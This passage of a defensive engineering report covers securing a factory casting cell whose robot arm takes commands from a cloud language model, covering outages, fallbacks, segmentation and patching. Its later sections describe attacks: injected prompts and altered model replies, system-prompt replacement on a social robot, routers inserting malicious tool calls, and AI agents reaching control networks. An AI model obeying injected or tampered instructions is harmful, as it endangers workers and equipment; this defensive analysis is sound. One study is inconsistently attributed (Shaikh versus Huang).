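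It is less clear that an on-site model is safer from tampering. Running the model locally removes the danger of a break-in at the provider, but the local server would be on the plant network, which ransomware gangs reach through vendors' remote access. Chigullapally and colleagues note that factories often delay or skip patches because installing them means halting production. The casting cell works only one shift, so staff could install patches at night without stopping work. A downloaded model may also have a backdoor trained into it.

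A cloud model is a reasonable choice for the casting cell if the castings aren't secret, because planning can be delayed and the arm can run without the planner for a while. A defence supplier would have good reason to accept a weaker model to keep it on site. A model on the robot would mainly help with motion control, which this cell's tested skills already handle.

Whichever they choose, CISA and ASD's ACSC want buyers to settle several matters with vendors in advance. For the casting cell, the questions to the robot maker and the model provider would include:

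- Which parts of the product contain AI, and where do the models run?
- Where does our data go, how long do you store it, and do you train on it?
- Will you tell us if you discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action?
- Can the product work on our premises, or without a permanent internet connection?
- Can we switch the AI features off ourselves?

The last two also determine what the cell can do during an outage.

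### What an availability promise covers

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* commits the company to 99.5% monthly uptime, which allows 3.6 hours of outage in a 30-day month. For models that Google designates for "shorter availability", the commitment is 95%, which allows 36 hours.

If the 3.6 hours of downtime were spread evenly over the month, the casting cell would miss 44 of its 8,800 choices, which would hardly affect its work. If they came in a single block during working hours, it would miss 180, nearly half a shift's worth.

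The definition of downtime also excludes many failures that could delay the arm. Google Cloud counts only periods of five minutes or more in which over 5% of valid requests fail on its own servers. At a steady error rate of 4%, the cell would lose 16 choices every shift, but Google would record no downtime. Google also doesn't count refusals because of a quota, or requests that fail because the customer set a shorter deadline than the server's default. A robot cell needs a short deadline, so some of the failures that affect it most may not count as downtime.

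Some older Gemini models have a separate speed target for customers who reserve capacity. It covers only replies of more than 75 tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, so a reply containing just a skill name and two parameters would usually be too short to qualify. Timing starts when the first piece of the answer arrives, so any wait before that doesn't count.

If Google misses a target, the customer can claim a credit of 10% to 50% of the month's bill for the service, but must apply within 30 days and supply logs. The credit is unrelated to what an idle mill costs the factory. The edge server's own record of late and failed replies is therefore a better basis for planning than the 99.5%.

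### The outage of June 2025

Late in the evening of 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a routine operating-system update cut the network connections of many of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reports that about 25% of API requests, which come from customers' software such as the edge server, failed at the peak. The worst period ran from 2 to 8 a.m. the next day. The API took nearly 13 hours to recover fully, partly because the engineers had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the connections.

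The worst six hours were 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. German time. A casting cell in Germany running from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. would have sent about 250 requests during those hours and lost up to 62 of them. Those six hours alone exceed the 3.6 hours a month that a 99.5% availability promise allows.

A partial failure like this is hard to handle because most requests still succeed. A cell that switched to its fallback after every failure and back after every success would have switched dozens of times that day. Retrying each failed request once would have reduced the losses to about 16 if the attempts failed independently, though in a capacity shortage they may not. Retries also add to the load. OpenAI describes a different outage in which unexpected retries by its own internal services multiplied the traffic after a brief loss of database capacity. Thousands of edge servers retrying at once could worsen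 a shortage in the same way, so a single retry after a short random pause is a sensible limit.

The edge server has to detect such failures itself, because the provider's announcement may come too late. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) covers an incident on 29 September 2026. Errors began at 14:00 UTC, the first notice appeared at 14:21, and the first mention of failing API requests came at 14:28. By then the casting cell would have sent about 23 requests. The service may also fail again soon after an outage ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents in four days that July.

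### Slow replies, quotas and flooding

A slow service can cause more trouble than one that is down, because the edge server has no clear signal to stop waiting. For about two and a quarter hours on 2 June 2026, OpenAI's models took longer than usual to begin replying to some requests. During the same incident, the company's coding tool Codex rejected requests as if customers had sent too many, when an internal component had failed (OpenAI, 2026), so a quota error does not prove that the quota has run out.

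The casting cell sends only 50 requests an hour, but it could still run out of quota if it shares an account with an office chatbot or if a programming error makes the edge server repeat a request endlessly. A thief with the account's access key could also use up the quota on purpose. Giving the cell its own account and quota prevents the first problem, and capping the edge server at perhaps 100 requests an hour contains the second. Neither measure stops the thief or helps if somebody floods the factory's internet line with traffic. Either attack has the same effect on the cell as an accidental outage, in that no usable reply arrives and the fallback takes over.

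An attacker who can't influence the model may be able to use a flood of traffic to force the cell into its fallback, and then attack the fallback. If operators normally handled outages by bypassing the command checker and typing commands by hand, flooding would be an easy way to disable the checker. The fallback therefore needs the same checks as normal operation.

### When the model changes

An update to the model can change its choices without causing an error. The new version may still reply on time and name a real skill, but treat a slightly rusty casting as defective where the old version would have loaded it. Random variation makes such a change harder to notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently on different days.

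The factory should ask for a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one. It can then control when most changes happen until the provider retires that version, at which point the engineers should retest the cell before the new version commands the arm. Faults on the provider's side can also affect a version that nobody meant to change. In the first update of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October 2026, OpenAI said only that it was investigating "a potential issue". A customer could not have told from this whether to expect slow replies, missing replies or worse choices.

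The edge server can at least watch for unusual patterns. Suppose the model normally sends 2% of castings to the inspection table, or about four in a shift of 200. If it sends 20, the model or the castings may have changed, or somebody may have put labels on the pallet. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a process returns to its non-AI system. Here the threshold might be ten castings, after which the fixed program takes over until somebody has looked at the table.

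### A fallback for the casting cell

The agencies advise failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual work. In the casting cell this takes a few fixed rules and no AI:

1. The edge server numbers each request and allows 10 seconds for the reply, several times the usual delay. If no valid reply arrives, it pauses briefly and sends one new request.
2. If the connection fails while a skill is running, the arm finishes the skill. The routine is stored on the robot controller and needs no connection, and stopping halfway could leave a heavy casting hanging over the fixture. The arm stops early only if the routine detects a fault or the safety controller intervenes.
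3. The edge server discards every reply that arrives after its deadline or carries an old number.
4. After the second failure the cell switches to a fixed program, which loads and unloads castings in pallet order. It runs only for parts that engineers have already tested with it, and its commands pass through the command checker. For anything else, the arm parks and the touchscreen calls an operator.
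5. While the fixed program runs, the edge server keeps sending test requests but never acts on the replies. After 20 successes in a row, an operator may return control to the model between two castings.

The rule about late replies prevents accidents caused by outdated commands. Suppose the model chooses to load the casting at pallet position 7, but its reply takes 50 seconds to arrive. By then the fixed program has loaded that casting. If the edge server obeyed the reply, the gripper would reach for an empty position or, if it found another casting there, try to put it into a full fixture. The command checker might catch the mistake, but it would need accurate information about the fixture. The late-reply rule only compares a number and a time, so it needs no information from the shop floor.

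Requiring 20 successes stops the cell from switching back and forth. When one request in four fails, as at the peak in June 2025, the chance that any given 20 requests all succeed is about 0.3%.

A shop that mostly receives mixed pallets benefits less from a fixed program, because so much of its work needs the model. It can prepare for an outage by keeping some pallets of identical parts in reserve. In 3.6 hours, the robot could carry out 180 choices, enough to load and unload 90 castings, so five full pallets would keep the mill busy through an outage of that length.

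The operators also need to remember how to run the cell without the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Disconnecting the model service for an hour each week, while the cell has suitable parts, would keep the operators in practice and show whether the switch to the fixed program still works.

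## Separating robots from production-management and office networks

Switching off the model service would not stop an attacker who already has a computer on the plant network. Many robot controllers and PLCs act on any correctly formed message they receive. For example, an ordinary request in Modbus, a 1979 protocol still common in factories, contains a device number, an action code and some data, such as a value to write. It has no field for a password or signature, so a PLC can't distinguish a request sent by the right computer from one sent by a visitor's laptop. On a flat network, where every device can reach every other, an infected computer in the sales office could send the same request.

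Engineers have long protected robot controllers through segmentation, which means dividing the network so that only a few computers can reach the controllers. A cloud-hosted language model complicates this because its instructions have to cross those divisions.

### Five ways to misuse a robot controller

In *Rogue Robots* (2017), Maggi, Quarta and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano described how they compromised the controller of an ABB robot arm over the network. They sorted robot-specific attacks into five classes, and the table shows how they apply to the casting cell.

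| What the attacker changes | Possible result in the casting cell |
|---|---|
| Control settings, which govern how the motors correct their own errors | The arm overshoots and knocks the fixture |
| Calibration, which relates sensor readings to the arm's true position | The gripper closes slightly off-centre on every casting |
| The robot's program | The "load casting" skill makes a different movement |
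| The state shown to the operator | The screen shows the motors off when they are on |
| The robot's actual state | The arm switches to automatic mode while a technician expects manual |

Changes to the calibration or control settings would be the hardest to notice, because every skill would still look correct to an engineer who read it, and the command checker examines only a skill's name and parameters. The cell might spoil castings for days before anyone suspected a cause other than wear.

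A false display or an unexpected mode change is more dangerous to people, because technicians sometimes work inside the fence while the arm is in a slow manual mode. A safety controller with its own wiring to the mode switch and the technician's enabling button greatly reduces this danger.

ABB fixed the flaws, and robot software has changed a lot since 2017. The five classes are still useful because any controller has to correct its movements, store a calibration, run a program and keep track of its state.

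### A critical flaw in a current controller

In May 2026 the Danish company Universal Robots warned of a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its collaborative robots, or cobots. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a weakness in the Dashboard Server, an interface that lets other computers load, start and stop robot programs. PolyScope passed text from the network to the robot's operating system without neutralising the characters that the operating system treats as commands. An attacker who could reach the interface could therefore run commands on the controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

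A remote attack was possible only if the Dashboard Server was enabled in the robot's settings and the attacker could reach its network port. Universal Robots notes that it does not design its robots for direct internet access and that company firewalls typically prevent it.

Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, has less confidence in those firewalls. She says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks behind them are often flat, so an attacker may not find it hard to gain initial access. The cobot's control box is a general-purpose Linux computer with wired connections to other equipment. She thinks the mildest outcome is that an attacker takes complete control of one cobot, and the worst is the loss of a whole fleet and the machines attached to it.

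Attackers don't appear to have used the flaw. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation when it published *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) on 14 May. As of 30 October, OffSeq, a service that tracks vulnerabilities, still had no evidence of attacks and had found no exploit code in two of the main public collections.

Version 5.25.1 fixes the problem. Owners who can't install it yet can put the robot behind a firewall, restrict access to trusted computers, or turn off the Dashboard Server if they don't need it. A cell with a language model may well need it. For example, if the casting cell's arm ran PolyScope 5, the edge server might use the Dashboard Server to start the skills. The service would then have to be on, which is the first condition for the attack, whereas without the model it might have been off.

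### Attacks on manufacturing execution systems

Attackers have used flaws in the software one layer further up. DELMIA Apriso, from the French company Dassault Systèmes, is an MES with customers in the aerospace, car and industrial-equipment industries, according to SecurityWeek's *DELMIA Factory Software Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks*. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and it added three in Apriso within seven weeks in 2025:

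- **CVE-2025-5086**, added on 11 September, let an attacker run code on the server by sending data that Apriso unpacked without proper checks. It scored 9.0 for severity.
- **CVE-2025-6204**, added on 28 October, also let an attacker run code. NIST's *CVE-2025-6204 Detail* gives the affected versions as Release 2020 through Release 2025.
- **CVE-2025-6205**, added the same day, was a missing permission check that could give an attacker privileged access. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists its use in ransomware campaigns as unknown.

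Honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, also picked up exploit attempts. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center reported some against the September flaw in his podcast episode *Dassault DELMIA Apriso Exploit Attempts; Android Updates; 1.1.1.1 Certificate Issued*. More than a year later, on 2 November 2026, honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation still logged three connections aimed at the same flaw, according to GCVE.

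These records show that attackers tried to get into MES servers and sometimes succeeded. They don't identify the victims or describe any effect on a machine. Honeypots are usually on the open internet, so they mainly log attempts against servers that anyone can reach. A factory that keeps its MES off the internet avoids that route, though an intruder might still get in through the office network.

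Of the two best-documented flaws, CISA rated the one in PolyScope as automatable. MITRE's *CVE-2025-5086* includes CISA's assessment that attackers could not readily automate an attack on the other, in Apriso, yet attackers used that flaw. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that attackers choose targets at least as much for their reachability and value as for how easy they are to attack.

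In the casting cell, an intruder on the MES server could name the wrong milling program or put hostile text in an order's note. If the network were flat, the intruder could also send calls directly to the robot controller without going through an order.

### AI agents in an isolated laboratory

An attacker on an MES server has usually needed someone who understands industrial equipment to make a robot move. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported tests of whether AI agents could do this instead (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In an isolated OT laboratory, the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar systems and adapted when blocked. Starting from a compromised perimeter, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

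The laboratory represented a factory, and the equipment that moved included a robot arm (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達*). Accounts differ on whether the 16 minutes covers only reaching the control network (Townsend) or also manipulating physical equipment (Daws, 2026, *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*). Either way, the casting cell's model would make only about 13 choices in that time, and a factory without security staff on duty would struggle to respond.

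The tests began with the outer defence already breached, so the 16 minutes measure only how quickly the agents exploited that foothold. The time also depends on how Booz Allen had separated and monitored the laboratory's networks, and the agents' perfect record in one laboratory doesn't show how often they would succeed in real plants. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that the agents needed no prior knowledge of the site, so a factory can't rely on its unusual mixture of equipment to slow an intruder down.

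三村 also warns about authenticated connections from SCADA, the software that operators use to supervise equipment. An intruder who takes over a SCADA computer could use connections that the controllers already accept, without stealing a password. The edge server in the casting cell has this kind of connection to the robot controller.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection for industrial systems (*OT Cybersecurity for Business*). According to ExecutiveBiz, it has also introduced Vellox Labs Guile, which plants false cues on a network to lead attacking AI away from real systems, and has called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks.

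In a real intrusion at a Mexican water utility, attackers used commercial AI models to process the data they collected and refine their techniques, but failed to get into the OT network, according to a Dragos investigation recounted in Small Wars Journal (2026). They had no earlier experience of industrial targets. The models, the attackers' skill or the utility's defences could each explain why they failed where Booz Allen's agents succeeded. Dragos still concluded that commercial AI makes such attacks easier to attempt, and recommended secure remote access and strong authentication.

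### How the model link can undo existing separation

A factory that already keeps its robots apart from the office can lose that separation when it adds a language model, because the edge server connects to the MES, the camera, the robot controller and the internet. Any shortcut during installation can turn the server into a bridge:

- The integrator gives the edge server two network cards, one for the cell and one for the office. Everything works on the first day, and an intruder who takes over the server can cross between the networks without meeting a firewall.
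- Somebody plugs in a mobile-data router to avoid waiting for the IT department. The cell now has an internet connection that the company's firewall doesn't cover.
- The model service uses many network addresses, so an administrator allows the edge server to contact any address on the internet. Malicious software on the server could then send the factory's data anywhere and collect instructions from its owner.
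- The integrator leaves a remote-desktop program running after the installation, in case of problems.

Other cloud services can create the same openings. A predictive-maintenance service, for instance, also needs data from the robot, but it only has to receive readings, so the factory could send them through a data diode, which physically allows traffic in one direction only. A diode wouldn't work for a language-model planner, because the planner's replies have to get back to the robot to make it move.

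### Permitted flows for the casting cell

A safer design divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and lets traffic pass between them only through conduits, or controlled connections. Both terms come from IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards. The casting cell needs six zones:

- The **office zone** contains the production planner's computer and the rest of the business network.
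- The **DMZ** contains an order gateway, a model relay, a remote-access gateway and an update server. Nothing in it controls equipment.
- The **site zone** contains the MES.
- The **edge zone** contains only the edge server.
- The **engineering zone** contains the engineering workstation.
- The **cell zone** contains the robot controller, the PLC, the camera and the touchscreen.

The safety controller is also in the cell, but it has dedicated wiring and no network connection to the other zones. A technician has to plug in a laptop at the cabinet to change its settings.

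In the table, the source is always the computer that opens the connection, and the answer returns over the same connection. The firewalls block everything that the table doesn't list.

| Source | Destination | Protocol | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's computer | Order gateway | HTTPS | Office to DMZ | Enter orders and view production records |
| MES | Order gateway | HTTPS | Site to DMZ | Collect orders and deliver production records |
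| Edge server | MES | HTTPS | Edge to site | Read work orders and report loaded castings |
| Edge server | Camera | The camera's image protocol | Edge to cell | Fetch a photograph of the pallet |
| Edge server | PLC | OPC UA, read-only | Edge to cell | Read the state of the mill door and clamps |
| Edge server | Robot controller | The robot maker's command protocol | Edge to cell | Call one of the 12 skills and read the result |
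| Edge server | Model relay | HTTPS | Edge to DMZ | Send a request and receive the reply |
| Model relay | Model service | HTTPS, to the provider's named servers only | DMZ to internet | Pass on the request and receive the reply |
| Vendor's technician | Remote-access gateway | VPN with two-factor login | Internet to DMZ | Diagnose a fault by appointment |
| Remote-access gateway | Engineering workstation | Remote desktop | DMZ to engineering | Let the technician work under supervision |
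| Engineering workstation | Robot controller and PLC | The makers' programming protocols | Engineering to cell | Change or back up programs during maintenance |
| Engineering workstation | Update server | HTTPS | Engineering to DMZ | Fetch updates that staff have checked |
| Update server | Makers' download sites | HTTPS | DMZ to internet | Download updates |

HTTPS is the encrypted protocol that websites use, and OPC UA is a common protocol for reading data from industrial equipment. A working plant would also need rows for clocks, backups and logs.

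The robot controller can only receive connections, so it has no direct route to the internet. Robot makers sometimes offer cloud monitoring that would require such a route. If the factory wants that service, the edge server can collect the readings and send them out through a separate relay.

The factory opens the connections that carry requests to the model, so a stranger on the internet can't contact the edge server first. The relay keeps the edge server off the internet altogether. It is also a good place to enforce the cap of 100 requests an hour, because an intruder on the edge server couldn't lift the cap there.

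An outbound-only rule controls which side can open a connection but doesn't restrict what the reply contains. The firewall between the edge server and the cell can check addresses and, if it can parse the robot's protocol, perhaps skill names, but it can't detect whether the fixture is already full.

Vendor access needs the most care because intruders often get in through remote-access gateways. CISA cautions that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it, so an infected laptop in the vendor's office would be a problem even with a good password. The factory can keep the vendor's connection closed until a staff member opens it for a named technician and a fixed time. A key switch beside the arm could control the conduit between the engineering workstation and the cell, so that nobody could change a program until someone at the factory walked over and turned the key.

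#### Testing the design against four intrusions

If somebody plugs a laptop into the plant network near the MES and sends the forged call to return the arm to its home position, the firewall drops the message because it accepts skill calls only from the edge zone. Copying the edge server's address wouldn't help, because the message would arrive at the wrong port of the firewall. A call from a laptop plugged into a spare socket inside the cell could succeed, however, because no firewall stands between the laptop and the controller. Staff should therefore lock the cabinet and disable unused sockets.

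An intruder who takes over the MES through a flaw like those in Apriso could still send false orders. But under the connection rules in the table, the MES cannot connect to the robot controller. The intruder could therefore influence the robot only through orders that pass through the edge server and the command checker, and could not rewrite a skill.

An intruder on the edge server could do more, because the controller accepts calls from that computer and no firewall rule can distinguish malicious calls by the "load casting" skill from genuine ones. The edge server should run as little software as possible, and nobody should use it for email or web browsing.

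Separation has no effect on the printed pallet label, which reaches the model through a camera that is supposed to be there.

#### Introducing the rules without stopping the line

A mistake in the firewall rules can stop production just as an attack can, and CISA reminds companies to analyse the impact of defensive measures before deploying them. Engineers could run the new firewall for a week in a logging mode, which records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. A week of five shifts covers about 2,000 of the model's choices but would probably miss rarer traffic, such as that from a vendor's quarterly visit, so somebody should be ready to correct the rules for several months afterwards.

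### The maker's reply

In *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026), Martin Olesen, who heads software product management at Universal Robots, accepts that an attacker can use any device on a flat network to reach others. But he argues that a cobot is "a poor pivot point" for reaching other machines when the network is segmented, data flows are restricted and services are off by default. He also says that workers need not fear hackers making a cobot strike them today, because independent safety functions maintain the stops and the limits on speed and force even if an attacker controls the main computer.

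Researchers at the University of Waterloo identified the actions of a Kinova research arm with 97% accuracy using only the pattern of its encrypted traffic. Olesen calls this threat a "low-probability, low-impact concern". He objects that the researchers chose among a short list of known motions and trained their method on an identical robot, which an outsider watching a real factory could not do. His objection to the study is fair, but it concerns a much narrower threat than a takeover and doesn't apply to a flaw like the one in the Dashboard Server.

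Although their tone suggests more disagreement, Olesen and Mens both say that the danger depends on the network around the robot. Olesen describes a cobot in a well-segmented factory, while Mens describes the flat networks that she says are common. Both have a commercial interest, since his company makes the robots and hers sells industrial security. Neither says how many factories fit their description, so a factory should check its own firewall rules before taking reassurance from Olesen's.

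The PolyScope record supports Olesen so far, since a critical flaw went more than five months without a reported attack. Booz Allen's tests count somewhat against him, because agents that adapt when blocked may also find a segmentation mistake that a human intruder would miss.

Even where the arm is a poor pivot point, an attacker who wants to stop the mill doesn't need to go any further than the arm. The safety functions would limit injuries but would not prevent the arm from pushing a casting, at a permitted speed, into a fixture that is already full. In a cell with a language model, the edge server is also a much better pivot point than the robot. It bridges the IT and OT networks, and Olesen lists "ransomware on IT/OT bridges" among the dominant attacks on manufacturers. His argument is sound for the arm in a cell that follows the table of permitted flows, but it doesn't cover the edge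 server, which the model link adds.

### Patching when production cannot easily stop

Segmentation also gives a factory time to patch, though how much time it needs is disputed. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks Starts with Operational Risk Prioritization* (2026) says that AI is cutting the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation from weeks to minutes, while most factories take months to patch. The company sells a product for that gap. The PolyScope flaw doesn't fit its estimate of minutes, but months are plainly too long for an exposed MES. Dassault Systèmes patched the first Apriso flaw in June 2025, and CISA listed it as exploited on 11 September, 10 to 15 weeks later. Honeypot records from November 2026 suggest that a late patch is still well worth installing.

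Robots are awkward to patch because an update can change how a program behaves, so engineers have to retest it. Many arms also stay in service far longer than office computers. Universal Robots says its newer platform, PolyScope X, separates the operating system from the application so that security patches don't disturb the robot's programs, but this doesn't help the older arms already on factory floors.

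The order of patching can follow from two facts about each computer, namely who can reach it and whether attackers are already using the flaw. In the casting cell, that suggests the following:

1. **Remote-access gateway and model relay:** within days, because both communicate with the internet. Restarting the relay only puts the cell into its fallback for a few minutes.
2. **MES:** within three weeks if attackers are using the flaw, and sooner if the server is reachable from outside. CISA gave US federal agencies 21 days to deal with the October flaws in Apriso. The deadline doesn't bind a private factory, but it is a sensible yardstick.
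3. **Edge server:** after the end of a shift, in the same week as the fix appears if possible.
4. **Robot controller and PLC:** at the next planned stop, as long as the firewall restricts access to the vulnerable port and nobody has reported attacks.

Before updating the robot controller, the engineers should back up its programs and settings and try the new version on a spare or simulated controller. After the update, they should repeat the skill tests. Even if each of the 12 skills took 48 minutes to test, as "load casting" does, the 9.6 hours of testing would fit into the 16 hours between shifts. If a test fails, the engineers can restore the backup before morning.

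A line that runs day and night has no such gap. Its engineers can turn off services that the robot doesn't use and allow only named computers to reach the others, as Universal Robots advises. They can also use virtual patching, in which a firewall in front of the controller blocks messages that would exploit a known flaw. This would help in the casting cell even if the attacker had taken over the edge server, because the server's calls would still pass through the firewall. But the firewall can block only attacks that it recognises, and an encrypted command protocol may hide them.

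These temporary measures tend to become permanent, so the engineers should set a date for the update when they put the measures in place. If the mill can't stand idle during the update, an operator can load it by hand for the few hours the arm is out of service.

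## Protecting the connection to the model service

The casting cell's firewall rules let requests out and replies in, but they don't verify who wrote a reply or whether anyone changed it on the way. Preventing forged or altered replies depends on encryption and on the security of every computer that handles the messages, including those at both ends.

### One request and its reply

The edge server sends its requests over HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic with a protocol called TLS. Before sending anything, the edge server obtains the other computer's certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named server. If the certificate names the right server, is in date and was signed by a trusted authority, the two computers agree on new encryption keys. Anyone who records the traffic gets unreadable data, and replaying it later fails because the next connection uses different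 keys.

TLS protects a message only between the two computers that share a connection. Any computer that ends one connection and starts another to pass the message on can read it.

| Place on the route | Is the message readable there? | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Edge server | Yes | Read or change everything, redirect requests to another service, forge commands |
| Plant network and internet, if the edge server checks certificates | No | Block or delay messages, and observe their size and timing |
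| Plant network and internet, if it doesn't | Yes, to anyone who poses as the service | Read or change messages, redirect requests, forge replies |
| Gateway between factory and provider, if there is one | Yes | Read or change messages, forge replies, copy the service key |
| Model service | Yes | Read requests and forge replies for every customer |
| Cable from edge server to robot controller | Often, because many robot protocols lack encryption | Read, change, replay or forge commands |

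Replay attacks are mainly a danger on the last stretch of the connection, inside the industrial robot network. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes how an attacker who controls one machine on such a network can get between a control station and the devices it communicates with. The attacker can then resend captured data, changed or unchanged, without the computers on either side detecting anything unusual.

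### Intercepting a vacuum robot's messages

The closest experiment to an attack on this link used a household robot. In *From Prompts to Motors*, Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025) first simulated the exchange between robot and model on a command line, then built a tabletop version. Finally, they fitted a commercial vacuum robot with object-recognition software and a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer that connected the robot to ChatGPT.

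Huang and colleagues assumed a gray-box attacker who could intercept, change and insert messages between the robot and the model. The attacker injected prompts into the outgoing request in two of their four scenarios and manipulated the model's reply in the other two. In one example of a manipulated reply, the model sends a command to stop cleaning, but the robot receives a command to continue.

Shaikh and colleagues ran the scenarios with ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. They found that a remote attacker could cause unsafe behaviour by bypassing safety protocols, overriding motor commands and sending the user false feedback. All three models are old, and a current one might resist more of the injected instructions. A better model would not prevent altered replies, because the attacker changes them after the model has produced them.

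The experiment starts with an attacker who can already read and rewrite the messages, which TLS should prevent. The researchers chose this starting point because earlier work on language-model security had assumed the channel was secure. A correctly configured TLS connection between the robot and the model service would have stopped an attacker on the network in all four scenarios, but not one who controlled the Raspberry Pi.

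Some real robots have badly configured connections. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-52330* (2025), Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers did not check certificates properly, so an attacker could read or change their traffic and perhaps their software updates. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that certificate checking was switched off in a humanoid's connection to its chat service, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports the same fault in a humanoid's media-streaming software. When Mandalari tested consumer devices such as smart plugs and light bulbs, half failed interception tests.

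None of these products is a factory arm, but an integrator installing one could easily make the same mistake. Certificate checks often fail during installation, perhaps because a clock is wrong or the company's security software inspects web traffic using its own certificate. Somebody turns the check off to finish the job, and since everything then works, nothing prompts anyone to turn it back on.

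### Changing the instructions before they leave

Encryption also doesn't help if an attacker edits the request before the edge server encrypts it. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics that plugs into a PC and talks to people through a cloud model. A program on the PC offers a web interface for editing the robot's personality, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of each session). When this interface was on, the program accepted changes from any device on the local network without a login.

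The researchers first tried to mislead the model through conversation, using 11 handwritten prompts, and they count all 11 as failures. One prompt did get the model to save a false claim of administrator authority in the robot's memory, but no unauthorised behaviour followed in that session. They then replaced the system prompt through the web interface, once from the PC itself and once from another device on the network. Both attempts succeeded, and the robot replied in French after one and in Spanish after the other. Each attempt took two web requests and less than two seconds.

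Safety training makes a model less likely to obey a user who contradicts its instructions. Here the attacker had written the instructions, so the model was following them correctly when it changed language. The settings attack therefore didn't depend on fooling the model. The 11 failed prompts were too few to show that the model was hard to fool, since an automated attack would have tried far more.

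The researchers also found that a malicious web page could save a new personality on the robot's PC if somebody opened the page in a browser that could reach that PC. The browser's security rules blocked the second request, which would have activated the personality.

Speaking French is harmless, and the researchers did not test whether new instructions could misuse the robot's camera or motors. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub to see whether the fault was common, and examined 59 projects. Twelve were real robot or embodied-AI applications, and the researchers could check the code of 11. Ten of these explicitly let anyone who could reach them change something without logging in, and the eleventh was exposed by its framework's default setting. They were hobby and student projects, so the result is weak evidence about commercial robots. It is more relevant to a factory whose integrator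 builds the edge server's software with the same free tools.

In the casting cell, the corresponding settings are the standing instructions, the list of 12 skills, the name of the model and the address of the model service. An attacker who could edit the instructions might have every casting sent to the inspection table. Changing the address would be worse, because the edge server would then send its requests to the attacker's computer. Certificate checking wouldn't catch this, because the attacker's computer could have a genuine certificate for its own name, which would match the name in the altered settings.

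### Stolen keys and excessive rights

A model provider usually identifies a customer by a service key, a long secret string sent with every request. In a survey by the security company Thales, 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks said attackers had used credential theft against their cloud management systems (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

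Someone who steals the casting cell's key can run up its bill or exhaust its quota. The thief can't move the arm with the key alone, because the model's replies go to whoever sent the request. But if the account with the provider also stores the cell's instructions and past requests, a key with full rights would let the thief rewrite the instructions and read the customers' orders.

A vendor's cloud can also give a legitimate customer access to other customers' devices. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Anthropic's Claude Code to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with the access token for his own device. Nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded to him as if he owned them. He could access their live camera feeds and microphones, as well as floor plans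 of strangers' homes.

DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's message broker, the server that passes messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud. The broker verified that Azdoufal was a customer but not which devices belonged to him, so he could subscribe to messages from every device. His scanner collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI responded, correctly, that TLS encryption had always been in place, but encryption could not stop Azdoufal because he was at the legitimate end of the connection. DJI issued patches on 8 and 10 February, though the first did not reach all its servers and at least one other flaw remained open on 17 February.

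Certificates can have the same weakness as tokens. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (Tom's Hardware, July 2026) describes how a researcher copied the certificate from one Shark vacuum and used it to run commands with full administrator rights on others in the same Amazon cloud region. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, says it has fixed the flaw.

A robot maker that monitors its customers' arms through a shared cloud could make either mistake. The casting cell's arm is safe from both because its controller has no route to the internet. A factory with two cells on such a service can test the service by logging in with one cell's credential and trying to read the other's data.

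### Gateways and packages in between

Some companies send their requests through a router or gateway, which forwards them to several model providers and manages the keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router that ends the TLS connection handles everything in plain text. Whoever controls the router can collect secrets or rewrite the model's tool calls (structured requests for a program to do something), such as a skill call in the casting cell.

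*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers. Nine of them, about 2%, inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 routers misused credentials that passed through them. The paper itself examines four ways of tampering with a reply to a coding agent, from crudely replacing it to using a language model to make the addition blend in. An attacker on the casting cell wouldn't need to disguise the change, because a reply naming pallet position 12 looks as natural as one naming position 11.

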